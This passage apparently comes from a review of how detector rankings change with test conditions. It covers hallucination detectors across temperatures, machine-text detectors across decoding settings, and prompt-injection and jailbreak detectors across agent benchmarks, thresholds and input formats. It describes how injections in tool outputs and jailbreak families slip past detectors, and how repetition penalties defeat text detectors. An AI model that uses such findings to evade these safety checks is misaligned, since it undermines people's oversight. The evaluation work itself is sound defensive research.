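The largest change of order comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*. Their own detector samples ten answers and takes the model's middle-layer activations at the last token of each. It then estimates how many different directions the ten vectors point in. If σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of the matrix formed by these vectors and pᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ, then

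effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Ten identical vectors have an effective rank of 1, and ten vectors of equal length at right angles to one another have an effective rank of 10. Mistral-7B answered "3%" every time it was asked what share of the world's population died in the Second World War, and the effective rank was 1.0. Llama-2-13B gave varied answers about the symptoms of a rare skin syndrome, and the effective rank was 7.8.

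Wang and colleagues compared effective rank with five other detectors. Eigenscore also measures the spread of the activations. Discrete semantic entropy counts the samples in each meaning group instead of adding up their probabilities, and length-normalized entropy averages the samples' negative log probabilities per token. Self-verification is the counterpart of P(True) and uses the probability of "False". These are the average AUROCs for Mistral-7B on four question sets:

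| Detector | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1.0 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.677 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.644 |
| Eigenscore | 0.646 | 0.768 | 0.771 | 0.626 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.674 | 0.760 | 0.774 | 0.635 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.654 | 0.765 | 0.775 | 0.627 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.538 | 0.588 | 0.637 | 0.575 |
| Self-verification | 0.703 | 0.705 | 0.707 | 0.664 |

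Self-verification ranks first of the six detectors at temperatures 0.1 and 2.0, but fifth at 0.5 and 1.0. Its AUROC hardly changes between temperatures 0.1 and 1.0, while that of the effective rank detector rises by 0.10. Self-verification therefore leads at 0.1 because the other detectors do worse there. At 2.0 its AUROC falls too, but by less than theirs. The other five detectors all depend on how the samples vary, and their AUROCs rise and fall with temperature much as the disagreement detector's does in the two-answer example.

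Five of the 15 pairs of detectors changed order when the temperature rose from 0.1 to 1.0, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.33. Four of these reversals involved self-verification, and the fifth was between the two versions of semantic entropy, which were only 0.0005 apart at 1.0. The rankings at 0.1 and 2.0 were identical, even though 0.1 gives too little variation and 2.0 too much. The number of samples mattered far less than the temperature. Increasing it from ten to twenty at a temperature of 1.0 reversed only one pair, again the two versions of semantic entropy.

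At temperature 2.0, self-verification scored higher than effective rank on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries (0.701 to 0.603), but lower on the biomedical set BioASQ (0.687 to 0.728). The averages come from one 2023 model and have no confidence intervals. Wang and colleagues also labelled answers by word overlap with a reference, which can mark a correct paraphrase as wrong. Even so, a fall from first place to fifth is much harder to attribute to chance than the reversal between Degree of Uncertainty and SelfCheckGPT.

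Few deployed systems use a temperature of 2.0, but 0.1 is a realistic setting for a developer who wants consistent answers. If the developer also uses 0.1 for the detector's extra samples, disagreement scores lose much of their advantage.

### The best temperature depends on the questions

Samples often agree completely even at a temperature of 1.0. *From Tokens to Semantics* drew ten samples per question for most of its question sets. The share of questions with hallucinated answers whose samples all had the same meaning ranged from 39% on AmbigQA to 99% on a set of financial summaries. Standard semantic entropy is zero whenever all the samples have the same meaning, so it can't rank these questions.

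Raising the temperature should help by splitting some of these groups, and it did on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The researchers tested five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2 with their "Stacked" detectors, which are classifiers trained on both disagreement and token probabilities. Average AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.634 at a temperature of 0.5 and peaked at 0.706 at a temperature of 1.2. Over the full temperature range, the share of questions with only one meaning group fell from 89% to 79%.

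On AmbigQA, however, the average peaked at 0.700 at a temperature of 0.5 and fell to 0.461, below chance, at 1.2. AmbigQA's questions are ambiguous and often have several valid answers. For example, the number of jurors in a criminal trial depends on the jurisdiction. Extra variation between samples may therefore reflect the question's ambiguity rather than a model error.

These averages cover only one family of detectors, so they don't show whether the ranking changed. The sweep also left out CoCoA, which combines token probability with disagreement and led on AmbigQA at the standard temperature. The results do show that no single temperature suits every dataset. A comparison at 1.2 would favor the Stacked detectors on HotpotQA and make them look useless on AmbigQA.

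### Sweeps in which the leaders stayed ahead

Scores based on one answer have been steadier. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, built a monitor that estimates a model's accuracy on a type of task from the probabilities of its 20 likeliest next tokens. To check the monitor's inputs, they ran Phi-3.5-Mini on the same 500 mathematics problems at four temperatures, with three random seeds each. The sampler drew the answers themselves, so both the text and the errors could change. The AUROC ranges across seeds at the lowest and highest temperatures were:

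| Score | T = 0.3 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, 10th percentile of tokens | 0.812–0.834 | 0.801–0.831 |
| Entropy, 25th percentile of tokens | 0.795–0.820 | 0.783–0.808 |
| Sum of token entropies | 0.787–0.816 | 0.812–0.815 |
| Sequence probability | 0.769–0.787 | 0.798–0.813 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.706–0.717 | 0.767–0.799 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.664–0.693 | 0.679–0.705 |
| Perplexity | 0.629–0.660 | 0.713–0.737 |

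The same four scores rank highest at both temperatures, and Memoli Buffa and Del Corro conclude that the relative order holds. A developer choosing from these four would have done about equally well at either temperature. Two of them are sums over the whole answer, so their stable ranking may partly reflect answer length.

The order is less stable further down. The highest token entropy improves until its range overlaps those of two of the leaders. The lowest token probability beats perplexity at 0.3 and loses to it at 1.0, and their seed ranges don't overlap at either temperature. This is better evidence of a flip than the reversal in Hu and colleagues' test, although the seeds reflect only the variation from generating new answers, not from choosing other problems. A likely cause is that almost every long solution contains at least one improbable token at higher temperatures, so the minimum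 is less useful for telling whether the solution is wrong. Perplexity averages over all the tokens, so it can still reflect how many are improbable.

Changing the dataset had a larger effect on the rankings than changing the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the 10th percentile of entropy ranked first of 14 distinct scores on these mathematics problems but tenth on GSM8K, an easier set of school problems.

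*Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested a score that can also be computed from a single answer. The method averages the token probabilities within each word, averages each pair of neighboring words, and takes the negative log of the lowest pair average. Suppose six words have confidences of 0.95, 0.20, 0.90, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.95. The lowest single word is 0.20, which might be a rare name. The lowest pair is 0.40 and 0.50, which averages 0.45, so the score is −log 0.45, or 0.80. The method is meant to catch a run of doubtful words without giving too much weight to one unusual word.

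Qiao and colleagues sampled 512 TriviaQA answers from each of three models at temperatures of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0, with three seeds, for a total of 27 settings. Lowest Span Confidence had an average AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.763 for the best average over a fixed number of tokens and 0.744 for the lowest token probability. Its lead is more convincing because it beat the strongest of the fixed-token versions. The standard deviations across settings, about 0.07 for each score, are larger than the lead, but they include differences between models that affect all three scores.

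Lowest Span Confidence led on average but didn't win in every setting. When Qiao and colleagues took the most likely token at each step instead of sampling, Lowest Span Confidence beat the lowest token probability on TriviaQA for three of four models, but lost by 0.822 to 0.836 on Qwen2.5-7B. It could have had similar losses at particular temperatures and still led the 27-setting average.

### Why some sweeps find reversals

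The two studies differ most clearly in the kinds of detectors they compared. Wang and colleagues compared self-verification with scores that rely on variation between samples, and temperature controls how much the samples vary. Qiao and colleagues compared different summaries of the same token probabilities, so a temperature that makes those probabilities less informative is likely to hurt all of the scores. The ranking of these scores can still change, as it did when perplexity and the lowest token probability swapped places.

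Whether a study finds a change in ranking also depends on the range of temperatures it tests. In Wang and colleagues' results, self-verification came first only at 0.1 and 2.0. If they had tested only 0.5 and 1.0, they would have found effective rank first and self-verification fifth at both temperatures. The sweeps that found stable leaders all stayed between 0.2 and 1.0, so they don't show whether the same detectors lead outside that range.

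Some of the apparent disagreement comes from how the studies report their results. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro give a separate range for every score at every temperature, which shows a swap in the lower half of the list that a single average over 27 settings would hide. Where a swap occurs also affects how a study describes its findings. The same table supports saying both that the leading scores are robust to temperature and that two common scores change places.

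## Detectors of machine-written text under different sampling settings

Some detectors judge whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Their users see only the text and usually don't know which decoding settings produced it. Changing those settings alters the machine-written texts but not the human ones. A threshold that flags 5% of human texts therefore still flags 5% of them, but the share of machine-written texts it catches changes.

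### How the detectors work

The simplest detectors rely on the tendency of language models to pick likely tokens. A likelihood score is the average log probability that a scoring model gives to a text's tokens, and a high average suggests that a machine wrote the text. LogRank averages the log of each token's rank among the possible next tokens. The most likely token contributes ln 1 = 0 and the 40th most likely contributes ln 40 = 3.69, so a low average suggests that a machine wrote the text. LRR combines the two scores.

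Some texts are easier to predict than others, whoever wrote them. Curvature methods allow for this by comparing a text with close alternatives. DetectGPT has a second model produce about 100 slightly altered versions of the text, then computes

d = log p(text) − average log p(altered versions).

Alterations usually make a machine-written text less likely, so d is positive, but they can make a human text more or less likely, so its d is close to zero. NPR is a related method that uses ranks.

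Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, made this comparison about 340 times faster. Their method keeps the original text and considers which other tokens the model could have picked at each position. If μ is the expected log probability of such random picks and σ is their standard deviation, the score is

(log p(text) − μ)/σ.

Binoculars is similar to Fast-DetectGPT, but its score is a ratio rather than a difference. It also uses two closely related models, such as a base model and its chat version. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text.

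Developers build trained classifiers by fine-tuning a model such as RoBERTa on labelled examples of human and machine writing. The model learns whatever differences those examples contain, so this method doesn't depend on machine-written text being likely under a language model. RADAR, one such classifier, learned alongside a paraphrasing model trained to fool it.

### What truncation and penalties do to the text

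Top-k sampling, like top-p, drops unlikely tokens at each step, but it keeps a fixed number of tokens, k, instead of a fixed share of the probability. A repetition penalty divides the raw scores of tokens that have already appeared by a number such as 1.2, which makes them less likely to appear again.

Suppose four possible next tokens have raw scores of 10, 9.49, 8.80 and 7.70, which give probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The table shows the average log probability of the chosen token, calculated from these original probabilities. In the last two rows, the most likely token has already appeared in the text.

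| Decoding rule | Average log probability |
|---|---|
| Always the likeliest token | −0.69 |
| Top-p 0.8, or top-k with k = 2 | −0.88 |
| Temperature 0.5 | −0.91 |
| Plain sampling (temperature 1) | −1.14 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | −1.25 |
| Repetition penalty 1.2 | −1.45 |

If human writers average −1.30 at such positions, text from plain sampling averages 0.16 higher than human text, and top-p widens the gap to 0.42. A penalty of 1.05 narrows the gap to 0.05, and a penalty of 1.2 makes machine text less likely than human text, so the detector ranks human texts as more machine-like. Random variation largely averages out over hundreds of tokens, so even a modest gap can push AUROC close to 1, or close to 0 if human text scores higher. Fast-DetectGPT subtracts μ, but this does not help in this example because μ is −1.14 in every row.

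Measurements on real text support the first half of this account. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) checked how often human writers chose tokens that common settings would have ruled out. Across five open models, this happened for about 18% of tokens under top-k with k = 10, and 8% under either k = 50 or top-p 0.9. Looser truncation also made machine-written text harder to detect. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.95 lowered the AUROC of simple classifiers from 0.978 to 0.935.

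Garcés Arias and colleagues then tried sampling rules that exclude fewer of the words people choose. The least restrictive rule lowered AUROC by 0.14 or more on text from Qwen2-7B, but results for the older GPT2-XL were mixed. Truncation is therefore part of what makes machine text detectable, to a degree that depends on the model.

### A flip in the Fast-DetectGPT results

Bao and colleagues tested their method on text from five models released between 2019 and 2022, scoring each text with the model that wrote it. These AUROCs are averages over the five models and three datasets (news, Wikipedia passages and stories).

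| Detector | Top-p 0.96 | Top-k 40 | Temperature 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.9982 | 0.9921 | 0.9995 |
| NPR | 0.9734 | 0.9696 | 0.9833 |
| DetectGPT | 0.9648 | 0.9584 | 0.9646 |
| LRR | 0.9553 | 0.9522 | 0.9884 |
| LogRank | 0.9490 | 0.9250 | 0.9881 |
| Likelihood | 0.9317 | 0.8948 | 0.9780 |

The detectors rank in the same order under top-p and top-k sampling. At temperature 0.8, Fast-DetectGPT still ranks first, but DetectGPT falls from third place to last. Five of the 15 pairs of detectors reverse order between top-p and temperature 0.8, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.33.

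DetectGPT scores higher than LogRank under top-p sampling (0.9648 vs. 0.9490) but lower at temperature 0.8 (0.9646 vs. 0.9881). The order changes because LogRank's score rises while DetectGPT's barely changes. LogRank measures how highly tokens rank, and a lower temperature makes the machine's tokens rank higher.

The flip in the average is less clear within the individual datasets. On news, DetectGPT goes from a large lead over LogRank (0.978 against 0.929) to a virtual tie (0.983 against 0.984). On Wikipedia passages, it goes from a virtual tie to a large deficit (0.936 against 0.982). On stories, LogRank leads under both settings.

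### RAID and the repetition penalty

Most early test sets used a single decoding method, and some didn't report which. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built *RAID*, a benchmark of more than six million texts from 11 models, and tested 12 detectors on it. They generated the texts either by always taking the most likely token or by plain sampling, each with and without a repetition penalty of 1.2. They applied the penalty only to the open models because the closed ones did not offer it.

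Dugan and colleagues set every threshold to flag 5% of human texts, although one commercial detector, ZeroGPT, could not reach that rate. These are the percentages of sampled machine texts that six of the detectors caught:

| Detector | Chat models, no penalty | Chat models, penalty | Base models, no penalty | Base models, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 99.7 | 60.6 | 72.4 | 0.6 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 96.2 | 40.5 | 79.7 | 0.6 |
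| GPTZero (commercial) | 98.4 | 82.5 | 9.4 | 4.8 |
| Originality (commercial) | 97.7 | 72.5 | 89.0 | 51.2 |
| RADAR | 85.6 | 66.4 | 48.3 | 31.8 |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on GPT-2 text | 71.4 | 19.5 | 67.2 | 53.4 |

Dugan and colleagues stress that the penalty hurts every detector, but their results also show large changes in how the detectors rank. On text from chat models, Binoculars ranks first of 12 detectors without the penalty and fifth with it. On text from base models, which have no chat training, Binoculars leads the RoBERTa classifier by 5 points without the penalty and trails it by 53 points with the penalty.

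A detector that flagged texts at random would catch 5% of machine texts at this threshold. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT catch 0.6%, so the penalty has probably reversed their scores, as in the four-token example.

### Thirty-seven decoding settings

RAID tests one penalty and no truncation. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) covered many more settings in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*. They took 2,000 human texts from RAID and had Llama-3.2-3B write 37 counterparts to each. One used plain sampling, and the other 36 used six values each of temperature, repetition penalty, top-k, top-p and two further truncation rules, typical sampling and η-sampling.

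The study tested Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT under favorable conditions, with the model that wrote the texts as one of the scoring models. It also tested DNA-GPT, which has a model rewrite part of a text and counts the word sequences that the two versions share. A selection of the AUROCs shows how the order changes:

| Setting | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT | DNA-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.947 | 0.869 |
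| Temperature 0.9 | 0.945 | 0.873 | 0.490 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.020 | 0.369 | 0.169 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 0.973 | 0.890 | 0.489 |
| Top-k 50 | 0.954 | 0.866 | 0.509 |
| Top-k 1000 | 0.636 | 0.756 | 0.396 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 0.071 | 0.444 | 0.205 |
| Repetition penalty 1.20 | 0.016 | 0.477 | 0.037 |

Binoculars scores higher than Fast-DetectGPT in at least 23 of the 37 settings and lower in at least 10. Fast-DetectGPT scores higher at every temperature above 1, with repetition penalties, and with the loosest top-k and η-sampling settings. With a repetition penalty, Binoculars falls from first to last of the three detectors.

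Most of these reversals don't give a developer a better detector, because an AUROC of 0.44 is no more useful than one of 0.07. The exception is top-k with k = 1000, where Fast-DetectGPT leads by 0.12 and still works moderately well. The study reports no confidence intervals, but its test half has 1,000 human texts, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT fail in different ways under a repetition penalty. Fast-DetectGPT's scores for human and machine texts overlap so much that they barely distinguish the two. Binoculars still separates the two groups, but it scores machine texts higher than human ones instead of lower. Dubois and colleagues point out that adding a second threshold, to flag unusually high scores as well as low ones, would catch these machine texts. Binoculars would then probably lead again, though the second threshold would add false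 alarms unless the developer tightened the first. The ranking under a penalty therefore also depends on the threshold rule.

Tuning the repetition penalty alone probably lowers AUROC from a mediocre score to nearly zero, rather than from near perfect to null, as Dubois and colleagues conclude. Their near-perfect scores come from settings such as top-p 0.7, where Binoculars reaches 0.998. The penalty is applied to plain sampling, for which their tables give no AUROC. Top-k with k = 1000 is close to plain sampling, and Binoculars scores only 0.636 there.

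Perplexity, here the exponential of the average negative log probability, is 14.3 for the human texts, 2.7 for text generated with top-p 0.5, and 107.6 for text generated with a penalty of 1.05. The distance a setting moves the model's probabilities is almost uncorrelated with AUROC (about −0.06 for Binoculars and 0.05 for Fast-DetectGPT). The direction of the change matters more than its size, since strong truncation changes the probabilities a great deal but makes the text easier to detect.

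Some of the settings that are hardest for detectors matter less in practice because they produce poor text. Dubois and colleagues describe the output with high temperatures and strong penalties as often nonsensical, which a human reader would notice.

### Trained classifiers depend on their training settings

Dubois and colleagues also trained RoBERTa classifiers on text generated with different sampling settings. The table gives their accuracy, which cannot be compared with the AUROCs above. The mixture contains text from all the settings.

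| Training text | Tested on temperature below 1 | Tested on plain sampling | Tested on top-p | Tested on repetition penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature below 1 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Plain sampling | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Repetition penalty | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Mixture | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The classifier trained at low temperatures beats the one trained on plain sampling by 0.07 on low-temperature text but trails it by 0.31 on penalized text. The two classifiers have the same architecture, so the reversal comes from their training data. The classifier trained on the mixture is within 0.01 of the best result for every group of settings, which makes it the safest choice when the settings are unknown.

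That robustness does not extend to new human writing. Average accuracy fell to 72% when Dubois and colleagues replaced the BBC articles among the human test texts with news from another source. Mixing settings did little for the other detectors. Averaging the probabilities from all 37 settings inside Binoculars raised its AUROC at a penalty of 1.05 only from 0.071 to 0.099.

*WaveDetect* (2026), which breaks down RAID results by decoding method, also finds that a repetition penalty hurts trained classifiers less. On sampled text, RADAR scores 0.820 and Binoculars 0.893 without the penalty, but RADAR leads by 0.710 to 0.461 with it. The comparison uses RAID's texts, so it is not independent evidence that the ranking reverses.

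In *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), all eight versions of a trained classifier detected a larger share of machine-written text when it was generated with a repetition penalty, at a 1% false positive rate. One version's detection rate rose from 85.1% to 91.8%. Part of the gain may come from a different mix of models, since not every model offers the penalty. The ranking of the eight versions barely changed, with only one of the 28 pairs reversing (Kendall's tau of 0.93). This is probably because all eight use variants of one method and respond to the penalty in similar ways.

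A detector that needs no training can also be less sensitive to penalties. In *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a score from the least likely 15% of a text's tokens. The score combines the tokens' log probabilities with the spread of the model's predictions at those positions. That spread changes less than the log probabilities when a penalty forces the model to choose an unlikely token.

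Guo and colleagues tested the score on scientific text from GPT-5, varying the temperature, top-p and a frequency penalty, which discourages repeated tokens. The existing detectors got worse as the frequency penalty rose, while the new score stayed fairly stable. The sampling-based version of the score beat its strongest rival, Lastde++, by 0.941 to 0.910 in the standard test on the same kind of text. Its average lead across the different decoding settings was larger, at 0.12 instead of 0.03. Using only the standard test would have given the right winner but greatly understated its advantage.

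## Prompt-injection and jailbreak detectors on different benchmarks and thresholds

Detectors for prompt injections and jailbreaks usually score text before the model answers, so the model's sampling temperature doesn't affect them. Their rankings depend more on the benchmark and how many false alarms the comparison allows. A jailbreak is a prompt, usually from the user, that tries to make a model produce content it would normally refuse. Prompt injections reach the model through material it reads while working for the user.

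An AI agent calls tools to search email, open web pages or look up bank transactions. When an injection detector flags a tool's output, the software drops that output or stops the task, so a single false alarm can make the whole task fail.

### Fifteen detectors on three benchmarks

Liu tested 15 detectors and two language-model judges on three benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates an assistant that handles a user's workspace, travel, banking and Slack messages. Tau-bench, which is unrelated to the ranking statistic Kendall's tau, simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. BIPIA contains emails, tables and programming answers, with and without injected instructions.

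Both agent benchmarks include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls with no attack and no language model, which gave 339 harmless outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from tau-bench. Liu then repeated calls with attacks in place and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. An earlier attempt searched the outputs for the exact injected text. Because AgentDojo reformats long passages, this search wrongly labelled every output with one common attack as harmless. Detectors that caught this attack would therefore have appeared to raise false alarms.

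The table shows the percentage of injected outputs that nine of the methods caught at 1% false positives.

| Detector | AgentDojo | Tau-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
| Prismor | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 57.4 | 54.3 | 14.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 55.3 | 78.3 | 8.3 |
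| Sheltron | 20.1 | 95.2 | 57.2 |
| PIGuard | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 |

Excluding the judges leaves 15 detectors, which form 105 pairs. In 52 of those pairs, the detectors switch order between BIPIA and AgentDojo, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.01. Tau is 0.31 between BIPIA and tau-bench and 0.28 between AgentDojo and tau-bench. None of the three values differs significantly from zero, although a test on 15 detectors could easily miss moderate agreement.

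PIGuard ranks first on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo, where it misses almost every injection. Prismor beats Sheltron by 52 points on AgentDojo but trails it by 80 on tau-bench. Horizon-Labs leads both of these agent benchmarks, so a developer choosing the top detector would pick it using either one, but would pick PIGuard using BIPIA.

Changing the attacks within AgentDojo affects the ranking much less. Liu repeated the test with five other attack templates, two of them variants of one in the first set. By Liu's figures, only eight of the 105 detector pairs reverse, which gives a tau of 0.85, and the top six detectors keep the same order.

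BIPIA's attacks are more varied, and the ranking depends on their goal. Sheltron catches 87% of the injections that try to change how the model answers the user's question, while the Qwen judge catches 1%. On one group of attacks involving code, the judge catches 61% and Sheltron 16%. Changing the mix of these attacks could therefore change which detector has the better overall score. The judge's result may also depend on its prompt, which mentions unrequested actions but not altered answers.

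### False alarms on harmless tool outputs

Rankings by false-positive rate change less between benchmarks. Liu measured these rates at each detector's default threshold and found a rank correlation (tau) of 0.67 between AgentDojo and tau-bench, so roughly one in six pairs of detectors switches order. Horizon-Labs flags none of AgentDojo's harmless outputs and 0.7% of tau-bench's, while ProtectAI v2 flags 30.1% and 66.9%. The rates themselves are less stable than the order. For example, Prismor's rises from 6.5% on AgentDojo to 46.2% on tau-bench.

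ProtectAI v2 has a 30.1% false-alarm rate on AgentDojo's tool outputs. Because a task usually involves several outputs, these false alarms would stop 69.1% of the tasks. The same detector flags only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, so its false-alarm rate on ordinary prose did not predict this problem. The tool outputs that trigger false alarms are often trivial. For example, PIGuard gives its maximum score to a message confirming that a password has changed.

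The difference between 0.67 and 0.28 is partly due to different threshold rules. A detector that gives high scores to all structured text will raise many false alarms on both benchmarks at its default threshold. For the detection figures, Liu set a new threshold on each benchmark. This removes the effect of that tendency, so the figures measure only how well the detector separates injected outputs from clean ones.

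### Resemblance to the training data

Liu explains the detection rankings by arguing that a detector works on inputs that resemble its training data. Only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs have published enough for an outsider to check this. PIGuard's training set contains 1,116 BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half but none of the attacks in its test half. Liu's main results use only the test half, where PIGuard still catches 95.1% of injections. Excluding the training half lowered PIGuard's score by less than three points, so memorized attack text explains little of its success. But the attacks in both halves come from the same source and appear in the same kinds of emails, tables and code.

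The tau-bench results allow a more controlled comparison. The benchmark's 62 attacks come from a collection called InjecAgent, and PIGuard's training set includes 53 of them, though only as short standalone prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tau-bench outputs with one of these 53 attacks and 55.8% of those with one of the other nine, so training on the attack text didn't help when it appeared in an unfamiliar kind of input. By contrast, Liu found no attack text from the three tests in the Horizon-Labs training datasets checked. Those datasets do contain tool outputs with planted instructions, and Horizon-Labs leads both agent benchmarks.

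Sheltron fits this explanation less well. Its developers also trained it on agent inputs, yet on AgentDojo it performs far worse than Prompt Guard 2, whose documentation doesn't mention such training. Prismor's results suggest that the style of the attack matters as well as the format around it. Its developers trained it on prompts that address a model directly. AgentDojo's attacks also do this, but tau-bench's don't.

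In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained two neural classifiers, DistilBERT and DeBERTa, with and without extra harmless prompts that look like injections. The extra prompts almost eliminated false alarms on test prompts that the researchers had written in a similar style, but many false alarms remained on security-related prompts from public collections. This supports Liu's account, because the benefit was largely confined to inputs like the new training examples.

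The two kinds of harmless prompt also rank the classifiers differently. Shire and Kim included a simple word-based classifier, TF-IDF, which weights words and word pairs by how distinctive they are. These are the false-positive rates at a threshold of 0.5, without the extra training examples:

| Classifier | Prompts from public collections | Prompts written by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 31.4% | 48.1% |
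| DistilBERT | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| TF-IDF | 46.2% | 33.2% |

DeBERTa's false-alarm rate is about 15 points lower than TF-IDF's on the public prompts and 15 points higher on the written ones. Across five training runs, DeBERTa's rates had standard deviations of 5 and 9 points, so the reversal is larger than the usual variation between runs. Both sets contain prompts selected or written to be difficult, so a deployed detector would probably have lower rates on everyday traffic. On Shire and Kim's ordinary test set, DeBERTa flags only 1.2% of the harmless prompts and has an F1 score of 0.988.

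DistilBERT and TF-IDF also swap ranks when the subject of the text changes. DistilBERT has the higher F1 score on the ordinary test set (0.983 against 0.966), but TF-IDF leads on medical, legal, financial and programming text (0.951 against 0.889). Most of DistilBERT's losses are on programming text, where it catches 43.5% of injections and TF-IDF catches 91.6%. DeBERTa ranks first in both tests, so a developer choosing by F1 alone would pick it on either one.

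### The format of the input

AgentDojo presents its tool outputs in YAML, a text format in which each value follows a field name such as "date" or "subject". When Liu removed the field names, PIGuard's false-positive rate at the default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it still caught about the same share of injections. At a threshold set for 1% false positives, removing the names raised PIGuard's detection rate only from 2.1% to 3.0%. ProtectAI v2's rate rose from 0.5% to 13.2%, overtaking PIGuard's, though neither detector would be much use in deployment at these rates.

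Sheltron's source tag has a similarly uneven effect. Correctly marking tool outputs as tool results greatly reduces false alarms at the default threshold, as described earlier. At a 1% false positive rate, the same tag lowered detection on AgentDojo from 30.3% to 20.1% and raised it on tau-bench from 92.3% to 95.2%. A setting can therefore reduce false alarms at the default threshold while making the detector worse at separating attacks from harmless text.

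*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tests injection detection on web pages in HTML, Markdown and accessibility-tree format, the structured outline that browsers provide for screen readers. Among general-purpose models prompted to act as detectors, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranks first in all three formats, but the order of the other strong models changes substantially. Rankings also depend on the metric. Opus 5.5 has the lowest false-positive rate of the frontier models, at 3.8 to 4.8%, but BrowseSafe-Guard, a small dedicated detector, has a higher F1 score than every prompted model. Its F1 score is 98.3 out of 100 on HTML and about 93 on the other two formats, compared with 84 to 87 for Opus.

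### When the metric changes the winner

AUROC is the share of attacks a detector catches, averaged over all false-positive rates. Rates from 0 to 1% get only a hundredth of the weight in that average, so a detector can have a higher AUROC than another but catch fewer attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

Sheltron can take the user's request as an extra input, which might help it recognize instructions that don't belong. Liu found that adding the request raised Sheltron's AUROC on AgentDojo from 0.86 to 0.91 but reduced detection at a 1% false positive rate from 20.1% to 9.0%. The test has 585 harmless outputs, so at most five can exceed the threshold without breaking the 1% limit. A few harmless outputs with very high scores can therefore push the threshold above the scores of most injections, even if the average separation improves. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use of the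 request, and the developers may not have trained it on such inputs.

Results based on so few cases are also noisy. The Llama judge has a higher AUROC than the Qwen judge on AgentDojo (0.93 vs. 0.90) but a slightly lower detection rate (55.3% vs. 57.4%). The 95% interval for the Llama judge's detection rate is 26.6% to 75.2%, so this second reversal could easily be due to chance.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found larger differences among jailbreak detectors. They tested four detectors that read a model's internal state, plus one based on perplexity, on 12 families of jailbreak prompts. The most elaborate, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmless and half malicious. The linear probe uses the same 1,600 prompts as training data. These results are averages over the 12 families for Llama-3-8B-Instruct,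 with thresholds set on prompts from real users:

| Detector | AUROC | Caught at 5% false positives | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Perplexity | 0.595 | 23.3% | 16.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% |

The top three detectors by AUROC rank in the opposite order at 1% false positives. MTK leads the probe by 6 points at 5% false positives but trails it by 24 at 1%. The same reversal occurs on Mistral-7B, but on Vicuna-7B MTK leads on all three measures. On Llama-2-7B, perplexity has an AUROC of only 0.574 but still catches more prompts than MTK at 1% false positives (17.1% against 12.5%), largely because it catches every prompt in one family.

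Tehabsim and colleagues warn against using their results as a general ranking, because they had to adapt GradSafe and HiddenDetect to some of the models. MTK's AUROC may also be inflated. When Tehabsim and colleagues reran its released code with 50 random seeds, the seeds its developers had chosen gave the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on the fourth.

A detector can also have a high AUROC on a family of prompts and still catch almost none of them at a given threshold. On Llama-3, MTK has an AUROC of 0.918 on the SAA family but catches only 0.2% of its prompts at the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate. On Llama-2, it catches 11.4% of SAA prompts at an actual false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. The scores of these prompts are so close together that a small change in the threshold can take MTK from catching nearly none of them to catching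 nearly all. Eleven of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model missed more than 80% of the prompts in at least one sizable family, despite an AUROC of at least 0.85 on that family.

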